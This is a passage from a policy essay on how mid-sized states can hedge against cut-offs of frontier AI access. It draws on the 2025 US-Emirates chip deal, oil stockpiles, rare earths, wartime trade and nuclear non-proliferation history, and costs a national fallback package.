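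In May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. A preliminary agreement would allow the Emirates to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to press reports. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country about 50,000 H100s in total. In return the Emirates made three main commitments:

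- It would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home.
- It would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, including protections against passing on American technology.
- American companies would run much of the new capacity. About a fifth of the chips were to go to G42, and most of the rest to firms such as Microsoft and Oracle.

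Washington released the chips in stages. It approved the first licences under the deal, for American companies, in the autumn of 2025, reportedly after the Emirates had firm plans for matching investment. In November it authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42 itself, about a third of the company's planned annual share.

The bargaining condition explains why this worked. The harm from denial was high because Huawei could supply only a small number of weaker chips. Conceding required a moderate sacrifice, since the Emirates' state funds expected to earn a return on American data centres and the public terms did not require changes to oil policy or relations with Russia. The largest political concession was giving up Chinese technology partners, which G42 did before most of the chips were on offer, as we would expect from Drezner's argument.

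Most dependent states could not strike the same bargain because they lack the capital that the Emirates offered as part of it. A poorer country would have to offer something else, such as minerals, military bases or votes, and might have to concede more.

Washington also took a risk, because it cannot switch off the chips that G42 owns, and some members of Congress feared that the chips or their computing power would still reach China. Staged licences and American operators reduce that risk. They also mean that the Emirates has a large computing industry at home, but American law still governs most of its machines.

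## Which precautions held up, and their AI equivalents

The Emirates made their concessions after Washington had restricted their access to chips. A state can also take precautions while supplies still flow. Governments have mainly done this by stockpiling the good, buying from several suppliers, keeping domestic production in reserve, bargaining with rival powers, and gaining control of something the supplier needs.

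### Stockpiles: the 90-day oil reserves

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab embargo. Members that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, some governments own the oil themselves, while others set up a special agency to hold it or require oil companies to do so. A member may keep part of its stock in another country if an agreement between the governments guarantees access.

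An oil stock equal to 90 days of net imports lasts 90 days if imports stop completely, or 360 days if a quarter of them stop. Energia.gr's *IEA Study Measures Economic Benefits of Oil Stocks* puts the cost of holding the stock at $7 to $10 per barrel a year, at least half of which goes on buying the oil. A country with net imports of 500,000 barrels a day needs 45 million barrels, at a cost of $315 million to $450 million a year. Economic models of future oil shocks put the benefit to importing countries at around $60 per barrel a year.

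The reserves had their hardest test in 2026, when war in the Middle East blocked most tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. That equalled about 26 days of the strait's normal crude traffic, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). By May, Gulf producers had lost more than a billion barrels of supply, as New Energy World's *Oil market adapts to Hormuz shock as inventories continue to fall* (2026) reported.

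Oil also leaves storage slowly. IEA members in Asia and Oceania could release stocks at once, but those in Europe and the Americas started only at the end of March (IEA, 2026). Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reported that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October. That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, a tenth of the strait's normal flow of crude.

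Much of the stock was also crude oil, while the worst shortage was of diesel, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries. The United States, whose reserve consists of crude, promised 172 million of the 400 million barrels. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) describes record diesel prices in many markets and an agreement in October to release diesel first. In mid-November, European diesel still cost 77 percent more than before the war, according to *European diesel costs stay high as oil supply tops demand, IEA says* (Euronews, 2026). The releases helped steady supplies in the spring, which is what the IEA designed them to do. For a long shortage, the agency recommends other measures, such as new suppliers and other fuels.

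Australia had saved money by holding less fuel. Argus, an energy price agency, reported that the country had 50 days' supply at the end of 2025 and did not plan to reach 90. In May 2026 it announced a government-owned reserve of about a billion litres and higher minimum stocks for fuel companies (Pei and Lee 2026, for S&P Global). It therefore had to start buying when fuel was scarce and expensive.

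The AI equivalent of a stockpile is a set of model weights that the state may lawfully keep, plus enough chips to run them. Without the chips, a government can't use the weights, just as it can't use crude oil as fuel without a refinery. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips. They also advise states to store the weights on their own machines, because a website that distributes models can close as easily as a hosted service.

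Unlike an oil reserve, a reserve of AI models gives some return in normal times, because the state can use it every day. It can hold only open-weight models, though, and these go out of date. The state also needs to check what their licences allow.

Governments could borrow several of the IEA's rules. They could oblige banks and power companies to hold a fallback model, as some countries oblige oil companies to hold fuel. Small states could keep weights and chips in an ally's data centre under a treaty, as Estonia does with copies of its government databases in Luxembourg. Governments could also run emergency exercises, as the IEA has since 2002, because an untested AI fallback may not work.

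### Spreading suppliers: Japan's rare earths

Japan bought 93 percent of its rare earths from China in 2009. Chinese shipments fell sharply in 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. Chinese officials denied there was an embargo, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

Japan then put public money into mines abroad. It joined a trading company in lending to Lynas, an Australian mining firm that became the largest rare-earth producer outside China. Prices fell after the crisis, and the lenders had to ease the loan terms in 2016 to keep Lynas from going bankrupt, Quartz reported. In 2019 they changed the terms again and secured priority for Japanese buyers until 2038. By 2025 China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply had fallen to 66 percent, according to *Beyond Aid and Trade*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

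The average hid Japan's continued dependence on China for nearly all its heavy rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium that help magnets in electric cars withstand heat. Lynas mainly mined light ones. China tightened its controls again in 2026, after a dispute over remarks by Japan's prime minister about Taiwan. Caixin's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare-Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026) reported that China exported no dysprosium or terbium products to Japan in the first half of the year. In August, Japanese manufacturers could secure only about two-thirds of the rare earths they needed, and analysts expected the shortage to last until at least 2027.

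Japan's earlier loan still helped. In March Lynas agreed to reserve 75 percent of its heavy rare-earth oxide output for Japan, according to Caixin's *After China Curbs, Japan Secures 75% of Lynas’ Heavy Rare Earths* (2026). The national cost also looks bearable. Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan* cites a Nomura Research Institute estimate that three months of restrictions would cost about ¥660 billion, or 0.11 percent of a year's output. Most of that loss would fall on makers of cars and motors.

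### Spreading suppliers: soybeans from Brazil

Japan had an earlier shock from a friendly supplier. On 27 June 1973 the Nixon administration, worried about food prices at home, stopped American soybean exports. Japan bought about nine-tenths of its soybeans from the United States and used them for tofu, soy sauce and animal feed. Within days the administration let exporters fill half of their existing orders, and it ended the controls that autumn.

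Japan responded by helping Brazil farm the Cerrado, a savanna whose acid soils had kept most crop farmers away. From 1979 to 2001, a joint programme costing several hundred million dollars settled farmers on about 345,000 hectares. Brazil's soybean harvest grew from 5 million tons in 1973 to more than 30 million by 2000, and the country overtook the United States as the largest exporter in the 2010s. The programme explains only part of this growth, because the harvest was already growing fast and Brazil's own researchers bred soybeans for the tropics.

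Japan still buys roughly 70 percent of its soybeans from the United States, but it can now also buy from another large seller that competes with American farmers. Washington's cut-off lasted a few months and was not aimed at Japan, yet it gave Japan reason to help build up that competitor.

### Several AI vendors and tested switching

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent AI suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model as a fallback. Similarly, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the country's own security agencies to draw on diverse suppliers and to keep control of the systems they depend on.

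A second vendor from the same country helps less than a buyer might expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that each American vendor has a 5 percent chance of a separate interruption in a given year, and that there is a 2 percent chance of an order covering all of them. A ministry with one vendor then has a 6.9 percent chance of losing service. With two vendors, the chance of losing both is 2.2 percent, nearly all of it from the general order. A third American vendor would barely reduce that risk. The same pattern holds whenever one government can stop every supplier at once.

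The rare-earth case suggests that a state should also count its suppliers for each important use, because it may have five vendors for translation but only one for finding software flaws. The most capable hacking models come from a few American firms whose releases the White House now influences. In April 2026, according to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to extend its Mythos preview from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing power. Singapore's government told its parliament in May that it had no direct access to Mythos, and that nobody should count on early access to every new model.

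Moving ordinary work is easier. ORF Middle East cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese models' share of its weekly traffic rose from less than 2 percent in October 2024 to more than 45 percent by April 2026. Developers who use such a service have already prepared to switch, so a hospital with software built around one vendor would take longer to move.

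Chatham House warns that users can become locked in gradually as their data formats, connections and staff training become tailored to one product. It wants governments to buy only systems that work with several vendors' models, and to set aside money and agree terms with a replacement supplier in advance. A ministry could test this by running on its second vendor one day a quarter and recording which tasks fail. Chatham House adds that a state that buys from American, Chinese and European firms may make all three suspicious, particularly in defence.

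### Home production held in reserve: the Wahlen plan

In November 1940 the Swiss agronomist Friedrich Traugott Wahlen presented a plan to feed Switzerland from its own land. The country had grown about half its food before the war and was now almost surrounded by Germany, Italy and the territory they controlled. Wahlen wanted to expand its cropland from about 180,000 hectares to 500,000.

Farmers ploughed up pasture, cities planted potatoes in parks, and the government drafted workers to help with the harvest.

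| | Before the plan | Target | Achieved by 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland, hectares | About 180,000 | 500,000 | About 350,000 |
| Share of food grown at home | 52 percent | Close to full self-sufficiency | 59 percent |

Switzerland reached a little over half of the planned increase in cropland. Self-sufficiency rose by only seven points, and part of that rise came from people eating less. Land that had fed cattle now grew grain, so part of the extra grain replaced milk and meat, as it did in Britain and Denmark. But Switzerland never had to ration potatoes, fruit or vegetables, and the plan was good for morale. It still relied on grain imports, which needed the consent of both sides in the war.

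Switzerland still takes a version of this precaution. Since 1992 its cantons have had to protect about 438,000 hectares of good farmland from building, though farmers needn't plant grain on it in peacetime. The reserve therefore consists of the land, the skills and a plan to use them.

A state that took the same approach to AI would keep data centres, trained staff and open-weight models adapted to its own needs. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, such as a country's laws or texts in its language. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at a few million dollars per model. India's Sarvam models, for example, serve health and education in Indian languages. Such a model could keep public offices working after a cut-off, but like the extra Swiss cropland, it would cover only part of what the country used to get from abroad.

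### How independent national AI programmes are

A long American cut-off would harm most existing programmes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's sovereign AI index, in which about 70 percent of tracked projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the spending that governments have disclosed.

| Programme | What it is buying | What it still needs from abroad |
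|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Its Falcon open-weight models and a 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export permission |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN, a state company with plans for more than $100 billion of investment | American chips and rules |
| European Union | Four or five data centres of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| India | Sarvam models and a supercomputer that the Emirates are paying for | Foreign capital and chips |
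| Britain | Public computing, a testing institute and a national open-weight model | American frontier models and chips |

The British programme is among the more carefully planned. Britain's public AI capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and a group of British firms was due to release the national model in late 2026. But the main public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Britain's official documents do not claim it can catch up with the frontier.

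Many other governments have plans they can't yet carry out. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that many projects lack clear funding and technical staff. Few governments have worked out which tasks need a frontier model and which need only an adequate one.

### For and against a national frontier model

Only a domestic developer can keep improving a country's models if foreign suppliers stop providing new ones. Open-weight models are not a full substitute, because Washington or Beijing may limit their use or release. A country with its own developer also has engineers who understand foreign models well enough to test them, and its threats to stop buying those models are more credible.

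The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, made the opposite case for Australia after the June order. It points out that France, the Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested heavily without matching the leading American or Chinese models. It accepts that the money bought skills and some protection against interruptions. But in national security, where it thinks the quality of the model matters most, it would prefer early access to the best American models. It wants Australia to invest in minerals, data centres and specialised training data instead.

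A national model may also harm the state that pays for it. Leicht's example is French civil servants who struggle with a home-grown video-meeting service, then give up and telephone. He would give national developers modest support on the same terms as anyone else, and withdraw it if they become a drain on public money.

Whether a state should build its own model depends on whether a model some months behind the frontier can do the work the state cares about. If it can, a free open-weight model is usually enough, and the state can save the hundreds of millions of dollars that a frontier training run costs. If it can't, a national model that is also behind the frontier doesn't solve the problem. A national model is worth the cost mainly as insurance against the end of good open-weight releases. That insurance would be expensive for a mid-sized state to buy by itself, so it makes more sense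 for several states to share a developer, as Leicht proposes. Chatham House points to Airbus, which European countries set up together to compete with larger aircraft makers.

### Bargains with both sides: Switzerland and Sweden

The Swiss got through the Second World War partly by trading with both sides. Germany supplied nearly all their coal, and the Allies controlled the sea routes for Switzerland's overseas grain. In return for coal, iron and permission to trade, the Swiss sold Germany machinery and arms and let its freight trains cross the Alps to Italy. They also lent Germany the money for many of these purchases, and by 1945 it owed them about 1.1 billion Swiss francs.

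The Swiss National Bank also bought about 1.2 billion francs' worth of gold from the German central bank, which gave Germany a currency it could spend abroad. Germany had looted part of this gold from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1946 Switzerland paid the Allies 250 million francs to settle their claims. An independent commission was still examining the country's wartime conduct half a century later.

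Sweden made a similar bargain after Germany occupied Norway and Denmark in April 1940 and cut it off from the west. It sent Germany ball bearings and, until 1943, 8 to 10 million tons of iron ore a year, and received coal in return. It also let German soldiers make about two million train journeys across its territory in three years. Both Germany and Britain let a few ships a month sail to and from Gothenburg with overseas goods. Sweden stopped the troop trains in August 1943, when Germany was losing and the Allies were pressing harder, and ended most trade with Germany in late 1944.

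Both countries avoided invasion and kept their people fed, but in doing so they helped Germany to fight. Historians still argue about how much choice they had. Their bargains lasted because each side in the war wanted something from them. They had to renegotiate as the war went on, and they could not rely on a promise once the side that made it no longer needed them.

### Access guarantees in treaties and contracts

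An agreement on AI access would ideally cover events like those of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski want supplier states to publish their grounds for restricting a model, consult allies first, exempt allied users and offer some remedy for broken commitments. Contracts with firms should include notice and time to move to another model. Chatham House wants an agreement to state when the supplier may suspend it. Since the White House cited a shortage of computing power in April, an agreement should also specify how much use the customer is entitled to and what priority it has.

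Alliances do not guarantee access to frontier AI. Australia spent years negotiating exemptions from American export rules under AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and the United States. The Strategist's *Australia just learned an old lesson from the AI age* points out that these exemptions cover defence hardware and technical data, and do not clearly extend to a commercial model running in an American data centre. Australia also waited two months for access to the Mythos preview. Britain was reportedly lobbying for a list of approved countries that would get future models.

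Participants at the Stanford workshop doubted that American promises are credible enough, and expected a customer to need something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. A treaty would still make a cut-off politically harder, and it might put the customer on the list of exceptions when officials draw one up in a hurry.

A supplier at war could ask a customer for much more than the break with Chinese firms that the Emirates accepted, such as data, minerals or diplomatic support. A government that had put the supplier's models into its hospitals and armed forces would find it hard to refuse.

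### Counter-leverage and pooling: Galileo

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, by up to about 100 metres. It stopped in May 2000 but could still deny the signal in a crisis. European governments built their own system, Galileo, even though they were American allies and got GPS free. Russia restored its GLONASS satellites and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

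Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, about seventeen years after European governments started planning it. It had cost roughly €10 billion by the early 2020s. Private firms were supposed to pay much of the bill, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers covered the gap. Galileo works well, and many phones now use it together with GPS. However, Europe did not gain complete independence. In 2004 it agreed to adjust Galileo's signals so that the United States could jam them in a war zone without blocking its own military signal. In 2024, when Europe's rockets were not ready, American rockets launched four Galileo satellites.

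Britain learned that partners can cut each other off too. It had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, but after it voted to leave the European Union, the other members excluded it from the system's encrypted security service. Britain considered building its own satellites, at an estimated cost of £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020.

Shared compute is the nearest AI equivalent to Galileo. European countries already buy supercomputers together, and Chatham House suggests that Nordic or Gulf states could build data centres jointly because they have cool weather or cheap energy. A written rule on who gets the machines in an emergency would prevent disputes during one. Under the IEA's rule for oil, each member's share of a release depends on its share of the group's consumption. A compute rule would also need to state what a member keeps if it leaves.

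Some states make goods that American AI firms need and could use them as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory in AI chips. Chatham House wants governments to find such strengths, invest in one or two, and use them to bargain for guaranteed access to models. It also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers, and regards Google's purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, as a serious strategic loss for Britain.

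A threat to withhold hardware is hard to carry out. A supplier can switch off a hosted model in an hour, but a ban on memory chips would take months to hurt American data centres, while South Korea's firms would lose their best customers at once. ASML also relies on light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate. The Stanford workshop called this kind of leverage a depreciating asset, because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers look elsewhere. Japan, for example, began investing in the rare-earth producer Lynas after China first cut off supplies. The leverage is therefore most useful while a treaty is still under negotiation.

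### The hedges compared

| Hedge | Historical result | How it fell short | AI form | Main limit of the AI form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | IEA members released about 330 million barrels in 2026 and steadied supplies | Slow release, and too little diesel | Stored weights and chips to run them | The weights fall behind, and closed models can't be stored |
| Several suppliers | Japan cut China's share of its rare earths from 93 to 66 percent | Heavy rare earths still came from China | Several vendors and regular switching tests | One government can stop all its vendors |
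| Home production in reserve | Switzerland raised its food self-sufficiency from 52 to 59 percent | Far below the target | Domestic inference and adapted open-weight models | Covers essential work only, on imported chips |
| Bargains with both sides | Switzerland and Sweden stayed supplied | They helped Germany to fight | Access guarantees | Weak if the supplier needs nothing in return |
| Counter-leverage and pooling | Europe got its own navigation system | About seventeen years and €10 billion | Bargaining with lithography and memory; shared compute | Few states have such goods, and threats act slowly |

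### A package for a mid-sized state

The example here is a country of 20 million people with good universities, no frontier developer and no essential part of the chip supply chain. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that such a state could buy domestic inference for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, adapted models for single-digit millions each, and testing and training of staff for tens of millions a year. They describe the cost of legal control over data as modest. In the table, the amounts for law and switching are assumptions, and the others are one choice within those ranges.

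| Item | What the state buys | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic inference | 3,750 AI chips, with buildings and networks, at $40,000 each | $150 million |
| Electricity | 6 megawatts at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour | $32 million |
| Adapted models | Three, at $5 million each | $15 million |
| Testing and skills | A testing institute and training, at $30 million a year | $150 million |
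| Law and data | Rules on data and powers to inspect AI systems | $10 million |
| Second vendors | Contracts and switching tests, at $5 million a year | $25 million |
| Total | | $382 million |

The $40,000 price per chip is the middle of Woodward and Rogoyski's range for large clusters. The package costs about $76 million a year, or $3.80 per person. That is roughly a fifth of what a 90-day oil reserve would cost the country if it imported 500,000 barrels a day.

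With 3,750 chips, the state could run 58 copies of a model that needs 64 chips. If each copy answered 200 requests at once, together they could handle 11,600. That would be enough for about 230,000 officials, doctors and engineers if each had a request running for 5 percent of their working time. It would not cover the whole economy, so the government would have to decide in advance who has priority.

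This package would have covered most public work when Anthropic switched off its two models on 12 June 2026.

| Need in June 2026 | Covered? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work on Fable 5 | Yes, within hours | Another vendor, or Anthropic's older models, which stayed online |
| Sensitive government work | Yes, without interruption | An open-weight model on the state's own chips |
| Difficult software work | Mostly | Other American models, such as GPT-5.5 |
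| Private firms' work | Only if they had prepared | Their own second vendors |
| Finding software flaws with Mythos 5 | No | No equivalent the state could be sure of getting |

The second-vendor contracts and switching tests would have provided most of this benefit, although they account for only about 7 percent of the package's cost. The expensive domestic computing would have mattered far more if Washington had cut off access to every American model. Officials would then have moved to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April. US government testers judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, ORF Middle East reports. Most private firms would have had to use models hosted in China or go without. An additional ban on chip sales would have made little difference at first.

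Spending $382 million would still not have given the state access to Mythos 5, because the US government decided who could use it. Only an agreement naming the country's cyber-security agency as an approved user might have helped, and even then officials let American organisations back in first. The state could reduce its need for such a model by fixing basic security failings first. Woodward and Rogoyski think spending on this almost certainly buys more protection today than spending on training a model.

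## What cut-offs do to cooperation on safety

The testing institute in that example could do little if the supplier state stopped foreigners from examining its best models. Joint testing, incident alerts and agreed limits on AI all require some access to other countries' models, or at least some trust in what their governments say about them. Writers on AI policy disagree about whether cut-offs destroy that trust or help a supplier get safety commitments it could not get otherwise.

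Critics of denial argue that a government that has lost access has less reason to believe the supplier's warnings, because warnings of danger are also a convenient excuse for protecting a lead. These critics expect the government then to turn to substitutes, which may have weaker safeguards and which the supplier can't monitor. They also expect its specialists to stop testing the leading models, leaving fewer people to look for faults in them.

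One argument for controlling access is that other states want it, so a supplier can offer it in return for secure data centres, inspections or reports of accidents. A supplier that gives access to everyone loses this leverage. Control may also keep the most dangerous abilities in few hands while researchers work out how to make them safe.

Nuclear technology is the best precedent for both arguments. Like AI, it has peaceful and military uses, and one country began with a large lead. Over about thirty years the United States refused access, then offered it on conditions, then tightened the conditions.

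### The McMahon Act and Britain's bomb

British scientists helped to design the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to go on collaborating after the war. But in August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, barred the American government from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. The wartime agreements were secret, and McMahon reportedly said later that he would have written a different bill if he had known about them.

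Britain was already considering a bomb before the Act. In December 1945 ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, and in January 1947 a small group of them secretly decided to build the weapon. Losing American help made the work slower and more expensive. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

Working alone probably also made Britain's nuclear programme more dangerous. British engineers knew too little about how graphite stores energy under radiation. In October 1957 a plutonium reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire while its operators were trying to release that energy. Radioactive iodine spread over the countryside, and the government made farmers across about 500 square kilometres pour away their milk. The managers had also been pushing the reactors hard to make material for a hydrogen bomb, which ministers wanted partly to win back American cooperation.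 A freer exchange of reactor knowledge would have helped, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the fire.

In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share nuclear weapons information with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, because it had exploded a hydrogen bomb the previous November, after the United States had refused to help it build one. The two governments signed an agreement that July, and it is still in force. American alarm at the Soviet Sputnik satellite also helped bring about this cooperation.

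There was a good reason for the refusal. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in August 1949. His arrest in February 1950 helped end talks about restoring the exchange with Britain. But the McMahon Act could not have prevented the most damaging leak, because Fuchs passed on the design before it became law.

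### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to help other countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The recipients promised not to use any of it for weapons and accepted inspections, at first by Americans and later by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957.

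The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this trade a general rule. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed states agree to negotiate on disarmament.

Inspection works like an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure samples, seal containers, install cameras and check the amounts against the records. They aim to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a first bomb.

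President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain this, since many states relied on American or Soviet protection and others found the bomb too expensive. But access clearly mattered in some cases. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened its reactor financing and the wider alliance. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. This supports Drezner's argument that threats work best against friendly states, and often before anyone carries them out.

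The trade also failed in two ways that matter for AI. India never signed the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Another political scientist, Matthew Fuhrmann, found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Iraq signed the treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. Inspectors discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but states can choose whether to accept it.

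### The closed order book and the 1978 law

Most power reactors need uranium enriched from its natural 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent. In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium that non-communist countries bought. In mid-1974 its Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders because its plants had no spare capacity, and it made some already signed contracts conditional.

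Brazil was among the customers this left in doubt. In June 1975 it arranged to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with the enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology that the United States refused to sell. Brazil had wanted that technology anyway, but the closure, though not meant to coerce anyone, strengthened the case for finding another supplier. A shortage of AI computing power, which the White House cited in April 2026 when it limited access to Mythos, could have a similar effect.

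Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to set up Urenco in 1970, and France and its partners had founded Eurodif in 1973, so the American closure did not create these competitors. It can only have strengthened them, by making their promise of a second source more attractive. The spread of enrichment also harmed safety. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had started the job in 1972, so the closure did not cause this theft, but each additional supplier was another place from which the technology could be stolen.

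The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by requiring customers without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those that used nothing American. Washington also wanted more say over what these customers did with used fuel, and it applied the new terms to existing agreements as well as new ones.

The United States had promised to fuel India's Tarapur power station until 1993, and India refused to open its other nuclear facilities to inspection as a new condition of supply. France took over the supply in the early 1980s without requiring those inspections. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had secretly built an enrichment plant, and said it had begun the work after losing American fuel for its research reactors. The European Community declined to renegotiate its agreement with the United States, and American presidents waived the requirement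 every year until a new agreement took effect in the 1990s.

The principle worked better in the long run than these first results suggest. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspection in 1991, after civilian governments had replaced their military rulers. In 1992 the other main suppliers adopted the same condition, so a customer could no longer escape it by going to France. The suppliers weakened it in 2008 by exempting India, which agreed to inspection of its civilian reactors only. A condition on access seems to work better when all the suppliers impose it, and when customers know about it before they depend on the supply.

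### Relief for occupied Belgium

Safety testing might continue through a cut-off if both sides agreed to an exemption, as Britain and Germany did for food for occupied Belgium in the First World War. Belgium imported about three-quarters of its bread grain. When Germany occupied the country in 1914, the British blockade stopped the imports, and neither side wanted to feed the Belgians. Britain said an occupying army had a duty to feed the population, while Germany blamed the blockade.

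Herbert Hoover, an American mining engineer then in London, set up the Commission for Relief in Belgium in October 1914. Britain let its ships through the blockade, and Germany promised not to seize their cargoes. Later, under British pressure, Germany also agreed to leave the Belgian harvest to the Belgians. A few dozen delegates from neutral countries followed the food from the docks to the bakeries and reported violations. By 1919 the commission had delivered about 5 million tons of food to some 9 million people in Belgium and northern France.

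Some British ministers objected that relief helped Germany, which would otherwise have had to feed Belgium itself or face riots there. They were partly right, but the government allowed it anyway because Belgium was an ally and Britain wanted American goodwill. Germany also cared about American opinion, at least until 1917, when its submarines sank several relief ships. Each side could see what the other was doing and could end the arrangement. In the Second World War, Churchill refused to allow relief for occupied Europe, though Britain made an exception for Greece in 1942 after thousands had starved.

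### The blockade after the armistice

The armistice of 11 November 1918 kept the Allied blockade of Germany in force. The Allies said they would consider allowing food through, then argued for four months about how. They wanted Germany to hand over its merchant ships first, and Germany wanted a guarantee of food. France did not want Germany to pay for food with gold that France hoped to receive as reparations. The two sides reached an agreement in Brussels on 14 March 1919, and food began to arrive later that month. The Allies lifted the blockade in July, after Germany ratified the Treaty of Versailles.

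The continued blockade had some success, since the Allies got the ships and Germany signed the treaty, though Germany also faced a threat of invasion. But the blockade damaged German trust in the Allies. German schoolchildren's weight was at its lowest in 1919, by Cox's measurements, and Germans could no longer blame their hunger on the needs of a war. Nationalists cited the blockade for years as proof of Allied bad faith, and it added to the fear of blockade that Mulder blames for some of the aggression of the 1930s.

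The restrictions of June 2026 were trivial by comparison, and Commerce lifted them after 18 days. But foreign cyber-defenders waited longer for Mythos 5 than American ones, and the government had published no test for when the danger was over. Without such a test, a state can't tell whether a safety restriction is still needed, and will suspect that it isn't.

### Testers, staff and defenders

Three groups outside the laboratories need access to frontier models for safety reasons, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Governments want to assess the models, independent evaluators check developers' safety claims, and cyber-defenders use the models to find and fix flaws. The June order cut off foreigners in all three groups, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom presumably worked on model safety.

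Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published nine days before the order, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published its results in April. The EU had just received an offer of access, but the company had already chosen to exclude nearly every other government. The order left the few favoured allies without access too.

The damage to British testing did not last. By July the institute was working with its American counterpart on the Kimi K3 evaluation, which used leading American models with their safeguards off. That is deeper access than any customer gets, and it suggests that Washington values a partner with skills of its own, as it did in 1958.

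Other states have less to rely on because the administration has not published its August framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI contrasts the American scheme, which uses a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 publicly set out when the EU's AI Office may demand information about a model or evaluate it. But RUSI adds that developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

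### Secrecy, racing and the US-China talks

A cut-off could also push rivals to develop AI faster and reveal less about it. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further curbs will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. American officials reason similarly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason.

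The only earlier official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, supports the view that denial sours cooperation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* recounts that the Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, while the Chinese spent much of the time criticising American restrictions. No second meeting followed for two years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American side treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risks, while the Chinese side saw them as part of stabilising the whole relationship.

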